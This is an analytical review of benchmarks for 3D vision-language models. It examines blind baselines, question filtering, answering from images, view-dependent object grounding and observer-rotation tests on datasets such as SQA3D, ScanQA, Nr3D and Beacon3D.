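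Brown and colleagues distinguish guesses based on general knowledge, such as the height of a refrigerator, from guesses based on patterns in a dataset. For example, over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that some spatial relations in ScanQA keep appearing with the same objects. If chairs in the training answers are nearly always "under the table", a model can learn to connect "chair" with "under the table" without learning what "under" means.

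The wording of a question can even make a model contradict its own answer about the scene. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models about a table with no unicorn on it. GPT4Scene and Chat-Scene correctly answered that there was no unicorn, but when asked what colour the unicorn on the table was, both answered "white". The third model, 3D-LLM, answered "pink" to the colour question.

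### With and without the room

Ma and colleagues' comparisons use models from 2023 and 2024. All figures are refined exact match, in percent.

| Model and benchmark | With the scene | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| LEO on SQA3D | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| LEO on ScanQA | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| Chat-Scene on SQA3D | 57.2 | 51.4 |

Access to the scene raises LEO's score on SQA3D by 1.6 points, or about 56 of 3,519 questions, and doesn't improve its score on ScanQA. Chat-Scene gains more, 5.8 points, but a copy without the scene still gets nine-tenths of the full model's score.

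The weakness was already visible in *SQA3D* (2022), the paper that introduced the benchmark. In its blind test, a network without the scan scored 43.65%, while the same kind of network with the scan scored 46.58%. *LLaVA-3D* (2024) also raises doubts about whether ScanQA and SQA3D measure 3D understanding, although its own model had leading scores on both.

### Filtering SQA3D

To build a stricter test, Real-3DQA, Ma and colleagues trained blind copies of three models, LEO, Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM. They discarded every question that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from the text, and every question that any one of the three models answered correctly both with and without the scene. This left 1,485 of the 3,519 questions. The published counts of discarded questions are 112 for GPT-4o-mini, 1,197 for LEO, a further 459 for Chat-Scene and a further 232 for 3D-LLM, which add up to 34 fewer than the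 number actually removed.

LEO answered about 1,740 questions exactly right, and by these counts its blind copy got at most about 1,340 of those right. The blind copy therefore missed roughly 400 or more that LEO got right, and since their overall scores are nearly equal, it must have made up for most of them on other questions. So the scene changed many of LEO's answers, for better and for worse, but it doesn't account for all of the difference, because two training runs of the same blind model would also disagree on some questions.

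Ma and colleagues then tested five models on the remaining questions. The table gives plain exact-match scores in percent. The last column shows each model's score on the discarded questions, calculated from the published scores and the number of questions.

| Model | Used in the filter | SQA3D | Real-3DQA | Fall in points | Discarded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | yes | 47.8 | 7.5 | 40.3 | 77 |
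| Chat-3D v2 | no | 45.0 | 3.4 | 41.6 | 75 |
| LEO | yes | 49.4 | 14.3 | 35.1 | 75 |
| Chat-Scene | yes | 54.4 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 82 |
| GPT4Scene | no | 60.6 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 81 |

Ma and colleagues summarise this as a drop of over 60%. Four models lost more than 60% of their original score, but GPT4Scene lost only 45%.

Scores fell most on questions where common sense helps most. LEO's refined score went from 59.9% to 8.8% on questions about shape, and from 40.8% to 16.6% on spatial relations. The other four models also lost more on shape than on spatial relations. A model that can't see the scene can guess that a table is rectangular more easily than it can guess what stands beside it. Spatial scores were already lower before filtering, but the unfiltered average obscured this weakness.

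### How much of the fall is built in

Removing questions that a model got right lowers its score, whatever the reason it got them right. Suppose two copies of a model answer 100 yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each gets about 50 right, and both are right on about 25. If those 25 are removed, the first copy has 25 right answers out of 75, so its score falls from 50% to 33% even though it never used a language shortcut.

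Most of LEO's 35-point fall also follows from the way the test was made, since removing only the 1,197 questions in its own step of the filter would leave it with a score of about 23%.

Chat-3D v2 and GPT4Scene are more informative because the filter never used their answers. One model's score fell the most and the other's fell the least, so being used in the filter doesn't explain how far a model's score fell. Both also did about as well on the discarded questions as the three models used in the filter, so those questions were easy for models in general. A blind model had answered almost all of them.

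But Chat-3D v2 is an earlier version of Chat-Scene, so GPT4Scene is the only model truly independent of those in the filter, and its score fell least. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, where they filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. A model almost always dropped in the rankings when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. GPT4Scene's lead on Real-3DQA may partly reflect how different it is from the models in the filter. It also had the best score before filtering, so some of the lead is surely real.

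Lucky guesses also skew the set of questions that remains. If the answer to "Can I see the door?" is usually "yes", a blind model will answer "yes" every time. The filter then discards many of the questions whose answer is "yes" and keeps those whose answer is "no". A model biased towards the usual answer can score below 50% on these. Chat-3D v2's 3.4% is better evidence of a strong bias towards the usual answer than of how often the model would be right about an ordinary room.

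Some of the remaining questions may also be flawed. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators disagreed. Some SQA3D descriptions, for instance, are loose enough to fit both A and B. A model that answers for the wrong one fails, so the question stays in the set. Measuring human accuracy on the 1,485 questions would show how common this is.

Comparing each model with its blind copy on Real-3DQA does not avoid these problems. LEO scores 19.1% there and blind LEO 13.6%, so the gap has grown from 1.6 points to 5.5. But discarding questions that both copies answered correctly leaves LEO's lead at about 56 questions, and with only 1,485 questions remaining, that lead alone amounts to 3.8 points. Chat-Scene's lead over its blind copy shrank from about 204 questions to about 114, so on balance the filter removed questions on which the scene had helped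 Chat-Scene. On ScanQA questions filtered in the same way, LEO scores 6.1% and its blind copy 5.9%, so the scene still adds almost nothing.

Brown and colleagues used a better control, comparing their filtered benchmark with one that had lost the same number of questions at random. Their filters for VSI-Bench used only answer statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and removed 54% of the questions. The lead of a fine-tuned video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, over its blind version grew from 12.4 points to 16.7 after filtering but stayed at 12.4 after random removal. However, the filters skewed the benchmark by removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

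Real-3DQA shows that models can get most of an SQA3D score without the scene. The results don't measure how well models understand the scene when they have to use it. Ma and colleagues test that separately by turning the observer so that the right answer changes.

### Answering from pictures

Blind models, which receive only text, show how many questions can be answered without the scene. In *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks*, Jin, He and Yang (2025) asked how much a model can do with text and ordinary images. They call it "2D-cheating" when an image-based model solves a 3D task from rendered images of the point cloud. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B these images and a few example answers, without training either model on the benchmarks.

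With one picture of a single object, GPT-4o outscored the best 3D models on two tests, since a front view shows most of what these tests ask about. On 3D MM-Vet, which asks questions about an object's point cloud, GPT-4o scored 58.1, while ShapeLLM-13B, the best 3D model in the comparison, scored 43.2. GPT-4o was also slightly ahead of the best 3D model in an object-captioning test, with a CIDEr of 79.3 against 78.0.

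Whole rooms were harder. For ScanQA, Jin and colleagues varied the pictures:

| What the model received | CIDEr on ScanQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one view from above | 47.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, one view from above | 51.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, four side views together | 54.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, one view chosen from the position of the relevant objects | 53.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, the best-scoring of five views for each question | 71.2 |
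| ScanQA's original network, with the scan | 64.9 |
| LEO, with the scan | 101.4 |

To find the best-scoring view, they sampled 20 answers from each view and kept the view with the highest average score. They take the jump to 71.2 as a sign that image-based models could answer many of these questions from a good viewpoint. But this method uses the reference answers to choose the view. When they chose it based on the positions of the relevant objects, which is closer to what a good viewpoint means, the gain nearly vanished.

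One of their cases shows that the method can reward a guess. The question was what is under the long kitchen counter, and the reference answer was "brown kitchen cabinets". The model scored well when it guessed "kitchen cabinet" from a view that clearly showed neither counter nor cabinets, and worse when it answered "black dishwasher" from a view that did show the counter. Occlusion also hurt the position-based method, so its low score isn't only due to wording.

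Jin and colleagues argue that the tasks that truly involve 3D abilities are those on which image-based models trail 3D models. By that standard, ScanQA and SQA3D resist 2D-cheating. On SQA3D, GPT-4o reached 44.8% from one picture and Qwen2-VL reached 43.2% from four, while the best 3D model reached 52.6%. But the blind network from 2022 had already reached 43.65% with no picture. Like the 3D models, it had trained on SQA3D's questions and answers, while GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had seen only a few examples. This difference, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations, could account for much of the 3D models' lead.

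Later results support that explanation, because the lead often disappears once image-based models get the same training. The video-only model in *Spatial-MLLM* (2025) beats 3D-LLM, LL3DA and Chat-Scene on both benchmarks, though not Video-3D LLM. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, updated in May 2026, the fine-tuned image-based models scored highest on both. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also beat the average 3D model on SQA3D without fine-tuning. These comparisons show that high scores don't require a point cloud, but they don't show what the 3D encoder adds inside a given model.

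Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by balancing the questions instead of filtering them. From each ScanQA relation they made four questions: what is left of B, where A is relative to B, and the same two in reverse. A model gets credit only if all four answers are right, so a habitual pairing of an object with a relation no longer helps. This test resisted every kind of model:

| Model | All four answers right |
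|---|---|
| GPT4Scene, fine-tuned on images | 12.2% |
| LEO | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, images | 9.2% |
| Chat-Scene | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4, images | 7.3% |

These questions also don't state a viewpoint, so a model can give four consistent "left" and "right" answers from B's side of the bed and be marked wrong because the annotator stood on A's side.

### What an unfiltered score can support

A score on ScanQA or SQA3D estimates how often a model gives the expected answer to similar questions about similar rooms. That may be useful for ordinary rooms, but it is little help in predicting that the model will tend to fail when a black rectangle on the wall isn't a TV.

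The same score can also come from different abilities. *ViewMind3D* (2026) reports 50.75% on SQA3D for a system that uses OpenAI's o3 with no training on the benchmark. Blind LEO scores almost the same, but the o3 system can't have learned patterns from SQA3D's training questions.

For comparing models, the gap between each model and its blind copy is more useful than the model's score. Chat-Scene is 5 points ahead of LEO on SQA3D, and their blind copies are less than a point apart, so most of Chat-Scene's lead depends on the scene. Zhao and colleagues checked an improved training method in a similar way, though they removed the scene only at test time. On their benchmark of misleading and unanswerable questions, the new method led the older one by 5.1 points with the scene and by 0.4 without it. Because the gain almost disappeared without the scene, it is good evidence that the model was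 using the scene.

For viewpoints, even that isn't enough, because a model can use the scene and ignore the observer. When Ma and colleagues deleted the sentence describing where the observer is and left LEO the question and the scan, its score on SQA3D fell from 52.2% to 51.7%. LEO's token for the agent's position may have supplied some of the same information. If it didn't, LEO answers almost as well without knowing where the observer stands, and its score is no evidence that it can tell A's right from B's.

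## Testing whether the model finds the object described

If both lamps in a bedroom have white shades, a model asked "What colour is the lamp to the right of the bed?" can pick the wrong lamp and still answer correctly. If the model has to mark the lamp itself, the mistake is visible. Locating tasks therefore show how a model interprets "right of" better than question answering does, although a wrong choice doesn't by itself show what caused it.

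### Four errors and how to tell them apart

A asks for "the lamp to the right of the bed", which is the lamp at (3,2). A model can miss it in four ways:

- It gets the category wrong and marks the wardrobe, whose centre is also to the right of the bed's centre for A.
- It finds the lamps but uses nothing else in the phrase, and happens to choose the distractor at (1,2).
- It takes the anchor for the target and marks the bed.
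- It gets the relation wrong, because it confuses right with left or works out "right" from B's side, and marks the lamp at (1,2).

Ignoring the relation and reversing it can both end at the lamp at (1,2), so this phrase alone can't separate them. Three phrases from the same observer can:

| What the model does | "lamp to the right of the bed" | "lamp to the left of the bed" | "lamp nearer the wardrobe" |
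|---|---|---|---|
| answers correctly | (3,2) | (1,2) | (3,2) |
| ignores the relation, always picks one lamp | (1,2) | (1,2) | (1,2) |
| swaps left and right | (1,2) | (3,2) | (3,2) |
| ignores the category | wardrobe | (1,2) | bed or (3,2) |
| marks the anchor | bed | bed | wardrobe |

A model that always picks the lamp at (1,2) and a model that swaps left and right both score one out of three. They need different fixes, because the second model uses the room's geometry and its only error is the viewpoint.

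Testing one room isn't enough, because a model that picks between the lamps at random gets "left" and "right" both correct a quarter of the time and both reversed another quarter. Only a reversal rate well above 25% over many rooms would point to a wrong viewpoint. The common benchmarks don't pair their phrases like this, so researchers have to infer the kind of error from scores on different groups of phrases.

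### Has the view-dependent gap narrowed?

Nr3D, in which a model only has to choose among the true boxes, groups its phrases most usefully. "Easy" phrases have one distractor, as in the bedroom example, and "hard" phrases have several. Nr3D also separates view-dependent phrases (about a third) from view-independent ones.

*ViewSRD* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for its own network and several earlier ones. The table adds figures collected in *Zero-Shot 3D Visual Grounding from Vision-Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system called SeeGround. SeeGround prompts an image-based model, Qwen2-VL-72B, without training it on 3D data. All the others are specialised networks trained to locate objects. Scores are percentages, and the gap is the view-independent score minus the view-dependent one.

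| Method | Easy | Hard | View-dependent | View-independent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReferIt3DNet (2020) | 43.6 | 27.9 | 32.5 | 37.1 | 4.6 |
| 3DVG-Transformer (2021) | 48.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 43.7 | 8.9 |
| SAT (2021) | 56.3 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 50.4 | 3.5 |
| MVT (2022) | 61.3 | 49.1 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 1.1 |
| BUTD-DETR (2022) | 60.7 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 12.0 |
| ViL3DRel (2022) | 70.2 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 2.5 |
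| ViewRefer (2023) | 63.0 | 49.7 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 1.7 |
| MiKASA (2024) | 69.7 | 59.4 | 65.4 | 64.0 | −1.4 |
| CoT3DRef (2024) | 70.0 | 59.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 | 3.8 |
| SeeGround (2025) | 54.5 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 48.2 | 5.9 |
| ViewSRD (2025) | 75.3 | 64.8 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 2.0 |

Accuracy on view-dependent phrases has doubled since 2020, but the gap between these and view-independent phrases has not narrowed steadily. MVT reduced it to 1.1 points in 2022, and several later methods have larger gaps. A method's design seems to matter more than its date, since MVT, ViewRefer and ViewSRD all process the room from several directions and have gaps of 2 points or less.

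ViewSRD rotates the point cloud to four headings, gives each heading its own learned vector, and weights the headings by how well they match the phrase. When Huang and colleagues trained and tested the network with a single heading, it scored 60.8% on view-dependent phrases and 66.2% on the others. With four headings, it scored 68.6% and 70.6%, so the extra headings helped more on view-dependent phrases.

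A second part of ViewSRD addresses confusion between anchor and target. A classifier finds the word for the target, and a language model splits a phrase with several anchors into short sentences with one anchor each. Without this step, overall accuracy falls from 69.9% to 68.6%. With it, ViewSRD scores slightly higher on phrases with several anchors than on phrases with one (71.5% against 69.5%), while MVT scores lower (52.6% against 56.6%). Extra anchors should help, because each one rules out more objects. MVT's lower score therefore suggests that it mixes up the objects in longer phrases.

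A small gap in accuracy between view-dependent and view-independent descriptions is weak evidence that a network understands viewpoints. A network that guessed at random among objects of the right type, such as the lamps in a room, would score about the same on both. The two groups also contain different phrases, and many view-dependent descriptions state the viewpoint, as in "When you are facing the door, it's the couch on the left", so the network doesn't have to infer it.

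Freely worded phrases may also mention colour or shape, which lets a network find the target without using the relation. Sr3D's templates contain only a target category, a relation and an anchor. On Sr3D, ViewSRD scores 69.0% on view-dependent phrases and 76.2% on the rest. This 7.2-point gap is almost the same as 3DVG-Transformer's 7.1-point gap in 2021. The gap does not appear to have narrowed, although these gaps are less certain than Nr3D's because only about 4% of Sr3D's phrases are view-dependent.

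The easy and hard scores also need correcting for luck. Easy phrases have one distractor, so a model that recognises the category and then guesses is right half the time. ReferIt3DNet scored 43.6%, which is below that, so the model probably often chose objects of the wrong category. A model would match ViewSRD's 75.3% by resolving about half of the easy phrases and guessing on the rest. For hard phrases, the same calculation gives 47% resolved if there are three candidates and 53% if there are four. Lucky guesses could therefore account for the whole difference between ViewSRD's easy and hard scores.

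None of these results is for a 3D language model. Lin and colleagues know of no 3D language model before Qwen-3D with published Nr3D scores, and they report only its overall accuracy, 58.0% at an IoU threshold of 0.25. Qwen-3D also has to find the objects itself. It is still unknown whether 3D language models' accuracy on Nr3D differs between view-dependent and view-independent descriptions.

### Missed objects, poor outlines and unclear phrases

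Models score much lower when they have to find the objects themselves. In figures that Lin and colleagues collected, the specialised network PQ3D scores 66.7% on Nr3D when given the true object boxes and 52.2% without them. That loss comes from detecting the objects rather than from interpreting "left" or "right".

SeeGround makes it possible to separate detection errors from wrong choices, because its detector can be exchanged while everything else stays the same. It works in five steps:

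1. A detector lists the objects in the room with their boxes and labels.
2. Qwen2-VL picks out the anchor and the possible targets from the phrase.
3. A virtual camera at the centre of the room turns towards the anchor, moves back and up, and renders a picture.
4. The system places a marker on the visible part of each object.
5. Qwen2-VL receives the picture, the list of objects with their positions, and the phrase, and answers with the number of one object.

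On ScanRefer, SeeGround's accuracy is 30.7% with boxes from the detector OVIR-3D, 44.1% with boxes from Mask3D and 59.5% with the true boxes. Replacing Mask3D's boxes with the true ones therefore removes 15.4 of the 55.9 percentage points of error. In the other 40.5 points, SeeGround chooses the wrong object even though the objects are boxed correctly, except where the phrase describing the object is faulty.

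The choice of camera also affects accuracy. On Nr3D, replacing a view from above with the view towards the anchor raises accuracy from 36.9% to 42.3% on view-dependent phrases, but only from 46.8% to 48.2% on the rest. The new view is apparently often a good guess at where the speaker stood, but it fails for phrases such as "upon entering from the door", which describe a different position.

Li and colleagues also sorted the errors in 185 randomly chosen cases from ten rooms by hand, using four labels: spatial relation, category, viewpoint and location. Relation errors made up 19%, or about 35 cases if the percentage refers to all 185. The version given the picture made fewer category and location errors than the version given only text, but relation errors remained common.

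However, the labels overlap. If SeeGround chose the lamp at (1,2) for A, a reviewer could reasonably call this either a relation error or a viewpoint error. So the 19% may leave out some cases in which the system confused left and right.

Qwen-3D marks the target's points directly and needs no list of boxes. Lin and colleagues name incomplete object selection as one of its three common failures. On ScanRefer, the larger version scores 62.8% at an IoU threshold of 0.25, 54.7% at 0.5 and 43.7% at 0.75. A box that overlaps the target by a quarter or more is usually on the right object, so poor outlines probably account for most of the 8.1-point drop between the first two thresholds. In the 37.2% of cases that fall below the 0.25 threshold, Qwen-3D mostly chose another object or missed the target.

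Relying on a detector reduces accuracy more in unfamiliar scans. Lin and colleagues tested models on phrases for ScanNet++, a collection of rooms scanned with different equipment. Video-3D LLM, which chooses from a detector's proposals, fell from 58.1% on ScanRefer to 33.2% on ScanNet++. The smaller Qwen-3D fell only from 62.2% to 55.7%. The two models also differ in their language models and training, so the detector may not explain the whole difference.

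Some failures come from unclear phrases. In *Unveiling the Mist over 3D Vision-Language Understanding* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), people identified the intended object for only 69 of 100 phrases from ScanRefer's validation set. Rewriting the unclear phrases raised that number to 100. It also raised PQ3D's accuracy on the same items from 63% to 70%, with no change to the model. Unclear wording thus accounted for about 7 of PQ3D's 37 percentage points of error, and the other 30 remained even when people could identify every object.

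### Several phrases and questions about one object

The same researchers built Beacon3D, a benchmark with more careful wording. It covers 837 objects in 30 rooms, and each object has three phrases that single it out and three questions about it. People agreed with about 95% of the reference answers. A model gets credit for an object only if it gets all three phrases, or all three questions, right.

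Each specific phrase also has simpler versions. For the bedroom, these might be "the lamp nearer the wardrobe" and "the lamp", where either lamp is a correct answer to the second. A model that succeeds with the simple version but fails with the specific one has found the right category but the wrong instance. Huang and colleagues found more failures on the specific phrases than on the simple ones, so recognising the category is not the main difficulty.

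The table gives percentages for the ScanNet rooms. PQ3D and 3D-VisTA are specialised networks without a large language model. LEO originally could not locate objects, so Huang and colleagues added that ability.

| Model | Locating, average | Locating, all three phrases | Answering, average | Answering, all three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQ3D | 76.1 | 57.2 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| 3D-VisTA | 71.0 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 8.1 |
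| PQ3D with Vicuna-7B | 70.2 | 47.4 | 27.9 | 2.3 |
| Chat-Scene | 62.7 | 44.3 | 45.8 | 7.8 |
| LEO, extended | 22.0 | 3.8 | 43.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, given a text list of objects | – | – | 57.1 | 20.2 |

Huang and colleagues take the drop from the average to the all-three score as a sign that models understand objects poorly and are sensitive to wording. But part of the drop comes from how the scores are calculated, because the locating average includes the simple phrases, which are easier, and getting three responses right is harder than getting one right.

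A better baseline is a model whose successes are independent of each other. If Chat-Scene's attempts to locate an object were independent, all three would succeed about 25% of the time (0.627 cubed). The actual figure is 44.3%, so Chat-Scene tends to find an object from every phrase or from none. For its answers, the same calculation gives 9.6% and the actual figure is 7.8%, so a correct answer about an object hardly makes the next answer about it more likely to be correct. The comparison for answers is approximate because their averages include partial credit, but LEO and GPT-4o show the same pattern.

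Beacon3D also checks whether a model that answers correctly can locate the object in question. Huang and colleagues first tried this with PQ3D on the rewritten ScanRefer items:

| PQ3D | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| object located | 40% | 24% |
| object not located | 14% | 22% |

PQ3D answered correctly 62% of the time when it could locate the object and 39% of the time when it couldn't, so locating and answering are only loosely connected. The mismatch was larger on Beacon3D itself. Close to half of the correct answers were about objects the model had failed to locate, and close to half of the wrong answers were about objects it had located. A model that locates about half of the objects would produce these results if the two abilities were unrelated.

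Huang and colleagues say a model is taking a shortcut when it correctly answers a question about an object it failed to locate. Some of these answers probably are shortcuts, but a model can also answer "white" correctly because it picked the wrong lamp and that lamp is white too. The model also locates objects and answers questions as separate tasks, so failing to mark the right object doesn't prove that it used the wrong one when it answered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially for LEO, whose added ability to locate objects was poor.

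They also conclude that large language models make locating worse. When they replaced PQ3D's small language model with the much larger Vicuna-7B, its all-three score for locating fell by 9.8 points, even though Vicuna only produced the answers. They attribute the drop to the extra parameters, which they say disturb joint training when 3D data are scarce. The finding may not apply to newer designs, since Qwen-3D, also built on a large language model, scores 62.8% on ScanRefer, against 63.5% for the best specialised network.

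In Beacon3D, Chat-Scene and PQ3D do at least as well on phrases that involve a spatial relation as on those that involve appearance (57.8% versus 57.3% for Chat-Scene, and 74.5% versus 71.2% for PQ3D). But Huang and colleagues count viewpoint-dependent uses of "left" and "right" among the flaws of older datasets, so their results mainly apply to relations such as "next to the corner table", which hold for every observer.

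### Four questions about one relation

ScanReQA, the balanced test by Zhang and colleagues, applies the same all-or-nothing rule to four linked questions about one relation. With only the lamp at (3,2) in the bedroom, A's four questions and answers would be:

- What is to the right of the bed? The lamp.
- Where is the lamp, relative to the bed? To the right.
- What is to the left of the lamp? The bed.
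- Where is the bed, relative to the lamp? To the left.

The best model, GPT4Scene, gets only 12.2% of the sets fully right, and much of the difficulty comes from needing all four answers in a set to be correct. The next table compares the measured percentages with those expected if the four answers were independent.

| Model | One question | All four, if unrelated | All four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
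| LEO | 43.5 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Chat-Scene | 36.9 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 3D-LLM | 35.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| LL3DA | 24.1 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

LEO answers single questions correctly nearly four times as often as whole sets. It gets whole sets right about three times as often as it would if its answers were independent of each other, so they are somewhat consistent. The single-question accuracy used in these comparisons is uncertain, however, because Zhang and colleagues report 28.5% for LEO in another experiment on the same questions. With the whole scene masked, LEO still gets 21.7% of single questions right and Chat-Scene 28.8%, so some answers do not depend on the scene.

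The models do much worse on the reversed questions than on the originals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't use a relation they know to work out its opposite. But the original questions come from ScanQA, which several of these models trained on, so those questions may be easier because they are familiar. The models also get each question separately, so they can't reason from an earlier answer.

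The missing viewpoint lowers the scores further. Suppose a model knows exactly where every object is but not where the annotator stood, and every relation is like "left of". It would get half of the sets right if it picked one side of the room at random and kept to it for all four questions, but only one in sixteen, or 6%, if it picked again for each question. Relations such as "on" and "under" don't depend on the viewpoint, so the highest scores such a model could reach are above these figures. But a score near 10% could come from a model that measures space well and keeps changing its viewpoint.

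A simple improvement to the scoring would be to accept any set of four answers that are all correct for the same observer. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a score.

Reversal can also fail because of the frame of reference. If "in front of" depends on the direction a chair faces, two armchairs that face each other are each in front of the other. A test that uses "behind" as the opposite would then mark a sensible answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues had annotators remove relations that can't be reversed, which should have removed some of these cases.

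GPT-5.4's results suggest that the test itself causes a good part of the low scores. Given a text description of each object's category, position and size, it got only 4.0% of the sets right. It probably didn't know which viewpoint or wording the reference answers assumed, since it can surely compare two coordinates. With images it scored 7.3%, but there it was further handicapped because Zhang and colleagues joined 64 video frames into one large picture.

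In the second part of ScanReQA, the model chooses an object's coordinates from a list. LEO scored 0.3%, but 99.2% of its responses were unrelated to the question, so the score reflects the unfamiliar format more than LEO's ability to locate objects.

### Descriptions without the target's name

The word "lamp" in a description already rules out most objects in the room. *Surprise3D* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the object's name so that a model would have to rely on the spatial part of the description. People wrote more than 89,000 such descriptions for over 900 ScanNet++ rooms. Each writer fixed a camera position, described an object from there, and marked the object's points in the scan. The object could be hidden from the camera.

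There are four types of description. "Relative position" uses relations between objects, and "absolute distance" uses terms such as "closest". "Narrative perspective" places the reader in the room, for example on a sofa facing a blackboard. "Parametric perspective" specifies a position and orientation, such as facing away from the door towards the cabinet. A language model generated another 110,000 questions about common sense and people's intentions, and human annotators checked them.

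The removal isn't complete. Some of the published examples still name the target, such as "The chair closest to the door", and one describes it as "used for teaching". A description without a name can also fit more objects. For A, "The object to the right of the bed" could be the lamp or the wardrobe, so a lower score may partly reflect a more ambiguous description.

The table gives the percentage of predictions with an IoU above 0.25, before and after fine-tuning on the dataset.

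| Type of question | Chat-Scene | Reason3D | 3D-VisTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| common sense | 7.9 → 13.6 | 7.0 → 18.1 | 6.1 → 19.4 |
| relative position | 1.4 → 12.5 | 9.6 → 11.5 | 6.5 → 23.9 |
| absolute distance | 1.4 → 7.4 | 9.1 → 12.8 | 7.6 → 18.9 |
| narrative perspective | 0.0 → 14.0 | 8.4 → 11.3 | 6.5 → 25.8 |
| parametric perspective | 0.0 → 4.6 | 7.9 → 11.5 | 3.7 → 3.9 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores before fine-tuning to the loss of shortcuts. The experiment can't establish that, because the rooms, the scanning equipment and the style of the questions are also new. Chat-Scene found only 7.9% of the objects in common-sense questions, which need little spatial reasoning, so something more general was wrong. The experiment lacks a control that tests a second version of each description with the target's name put back. The difference in scores between the two versions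 would show how much the models depend on names.

The scores after fine-tuning are more useful because the models have then been trained on this kind of description. They remain low, at 26% or less on every spatial type. Huang and colleagues list the scan, images and question as inputs, but not the recorded camera position. Many descriptions use "left" or "behind" without stating the viewpoint, so the models again had to guess it.

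Parametric descriptions state the orientation, and Chat-Scene and 3D-VisTA score lower on them than on the other three types. Fine-tuning raised 3D-VisTA's score on relative position by 17 points but its parametric score by only 0.2. Reason3D doesn't share this weakness and scores between 11% and 13% on all four types. Each type has its own descriptions and targets, so even 3D-VisTA's low parametric score can't be attributed to the stated orientation alone.

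## Turning the observer and taking another's viewpoint

A clean test of viewpoint changes only the direction the observer faces, keeping the room, the observer's position and the question the same. Surprise3D didn't allow such a test, because its descriptions with a stated orientation also had different targets. Ma and colleagues built one into Real-3DQA.

### One question at four headings

Suppose someone stands in a bedroom facing the bed, with a door on the left, a window on the right and a wardrobe behind. They ask, "What can I see on my left?" The question stays the same as they turn, but the answer changes:

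| Turn to the right | Now facing | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | bed | door |
| 90° | window | bed |
| 180° | wardrobe | window |
| 270° | door | wardrobe |

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a list of the objects in each room, with their directions and distances. For each turn, the model rewrote the description of the observer and supplied the new answer. They instructed it to look for turns that changed the answer and to skip questions that had no clear direction. About 5% of its output was invalid, and reviewers corrected or discarded those cases. The final set has 750 questions that work at all four headings, which makes 3,000 test items.

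The table shows the percentage of the 750 questions that each model answered correctly at one or more headings, two or more, and so on. GPT4Scene works from images and has no 3D encoder. The other four models take 3D input.

| Model | At least one | At least two | At least three | All four | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-3D v2 | 23.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 3D-LLM | 33.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
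| Chat-Scene | 43.3 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
| LEO | 46.9 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT4Scene | 55.5 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 18.2 |

LEO's 0.4% is three questions out of 750.

The published score is the mean of the four shares, which equals ordinary accuracy, although Ma and colleagues present it as stricter because it penalises inconsistent answers. A question answered correctly at three headings counts towards the first three shares but not the fourth, so it contributes three quarters, which is also its accuracy. For LEO, (46.9 + 8.1 + 1.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 14.3%, the share of all 3,000 items it got right.

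When each question is asked at four observer headings, two different models can both have an average accuracy of 25%. One answers a quarter of the questions correctly at all four headings and the rest at none. The other answers every question correctly at exactly one heading, perhaps because it gives the same answer whichever way the observer faces. The share of questions answered correctly at all four headings is 25% for the first model and 0% for the second.

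### Does one right answer make another more likely?

As with Beacon3D, the fair comparison is with a model whose answers are independent of each other.

| | At least one | At least two | At least three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO, measured | 46.9 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| independent answers, 14.3% accuracy | 46.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| GPT4Scene, measured | 55.5 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| independent answers, 18.2% accuracy | 55.2 | 15.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

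The match is close. When LEO is right at one heading, its chance of being right at any other, calculated from the same shares, is 14.6%, compared with 14.3% overall. A model that could identify what was on each side of the observer and account for the turn would tend to get all four headings right or all four wrong. Chat-Scene's answers clustered this way when it located objects in Beacon3D, but they don't here.

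This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models don't answer from a stable layout of the room that they can rotate. Easy rooms make correct answers cluster, while giving the same answer at every heading spreads them out, since "door" is correct at only one heading in the example. These two effects could cancel out.

LEO may well give the same answer at every heading, because its SQA3D score hardly changed when Ma and colleagues removed the description of the observer, which is what the rotation test changes. If LEO always did this and the four correct answers always differed, then given its accuracy, 57% of questions would fall in the first column and none in the second. The measured figures are 46.9% and 8.1%, so repetition can't be the whole explanation unless many questions have the same correct answer at two headings.

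The models also have problems besides turning the observer. LEO got all four answers wrong on 53% of the questions. A model that recognised the bed, door, window and wardrobe but named one of them at random each time would average 25% and get all four wrong on only 32% of such questions. All five models did worse than that, so they must often have failed to find the right objects or to name them as the reference answers do.

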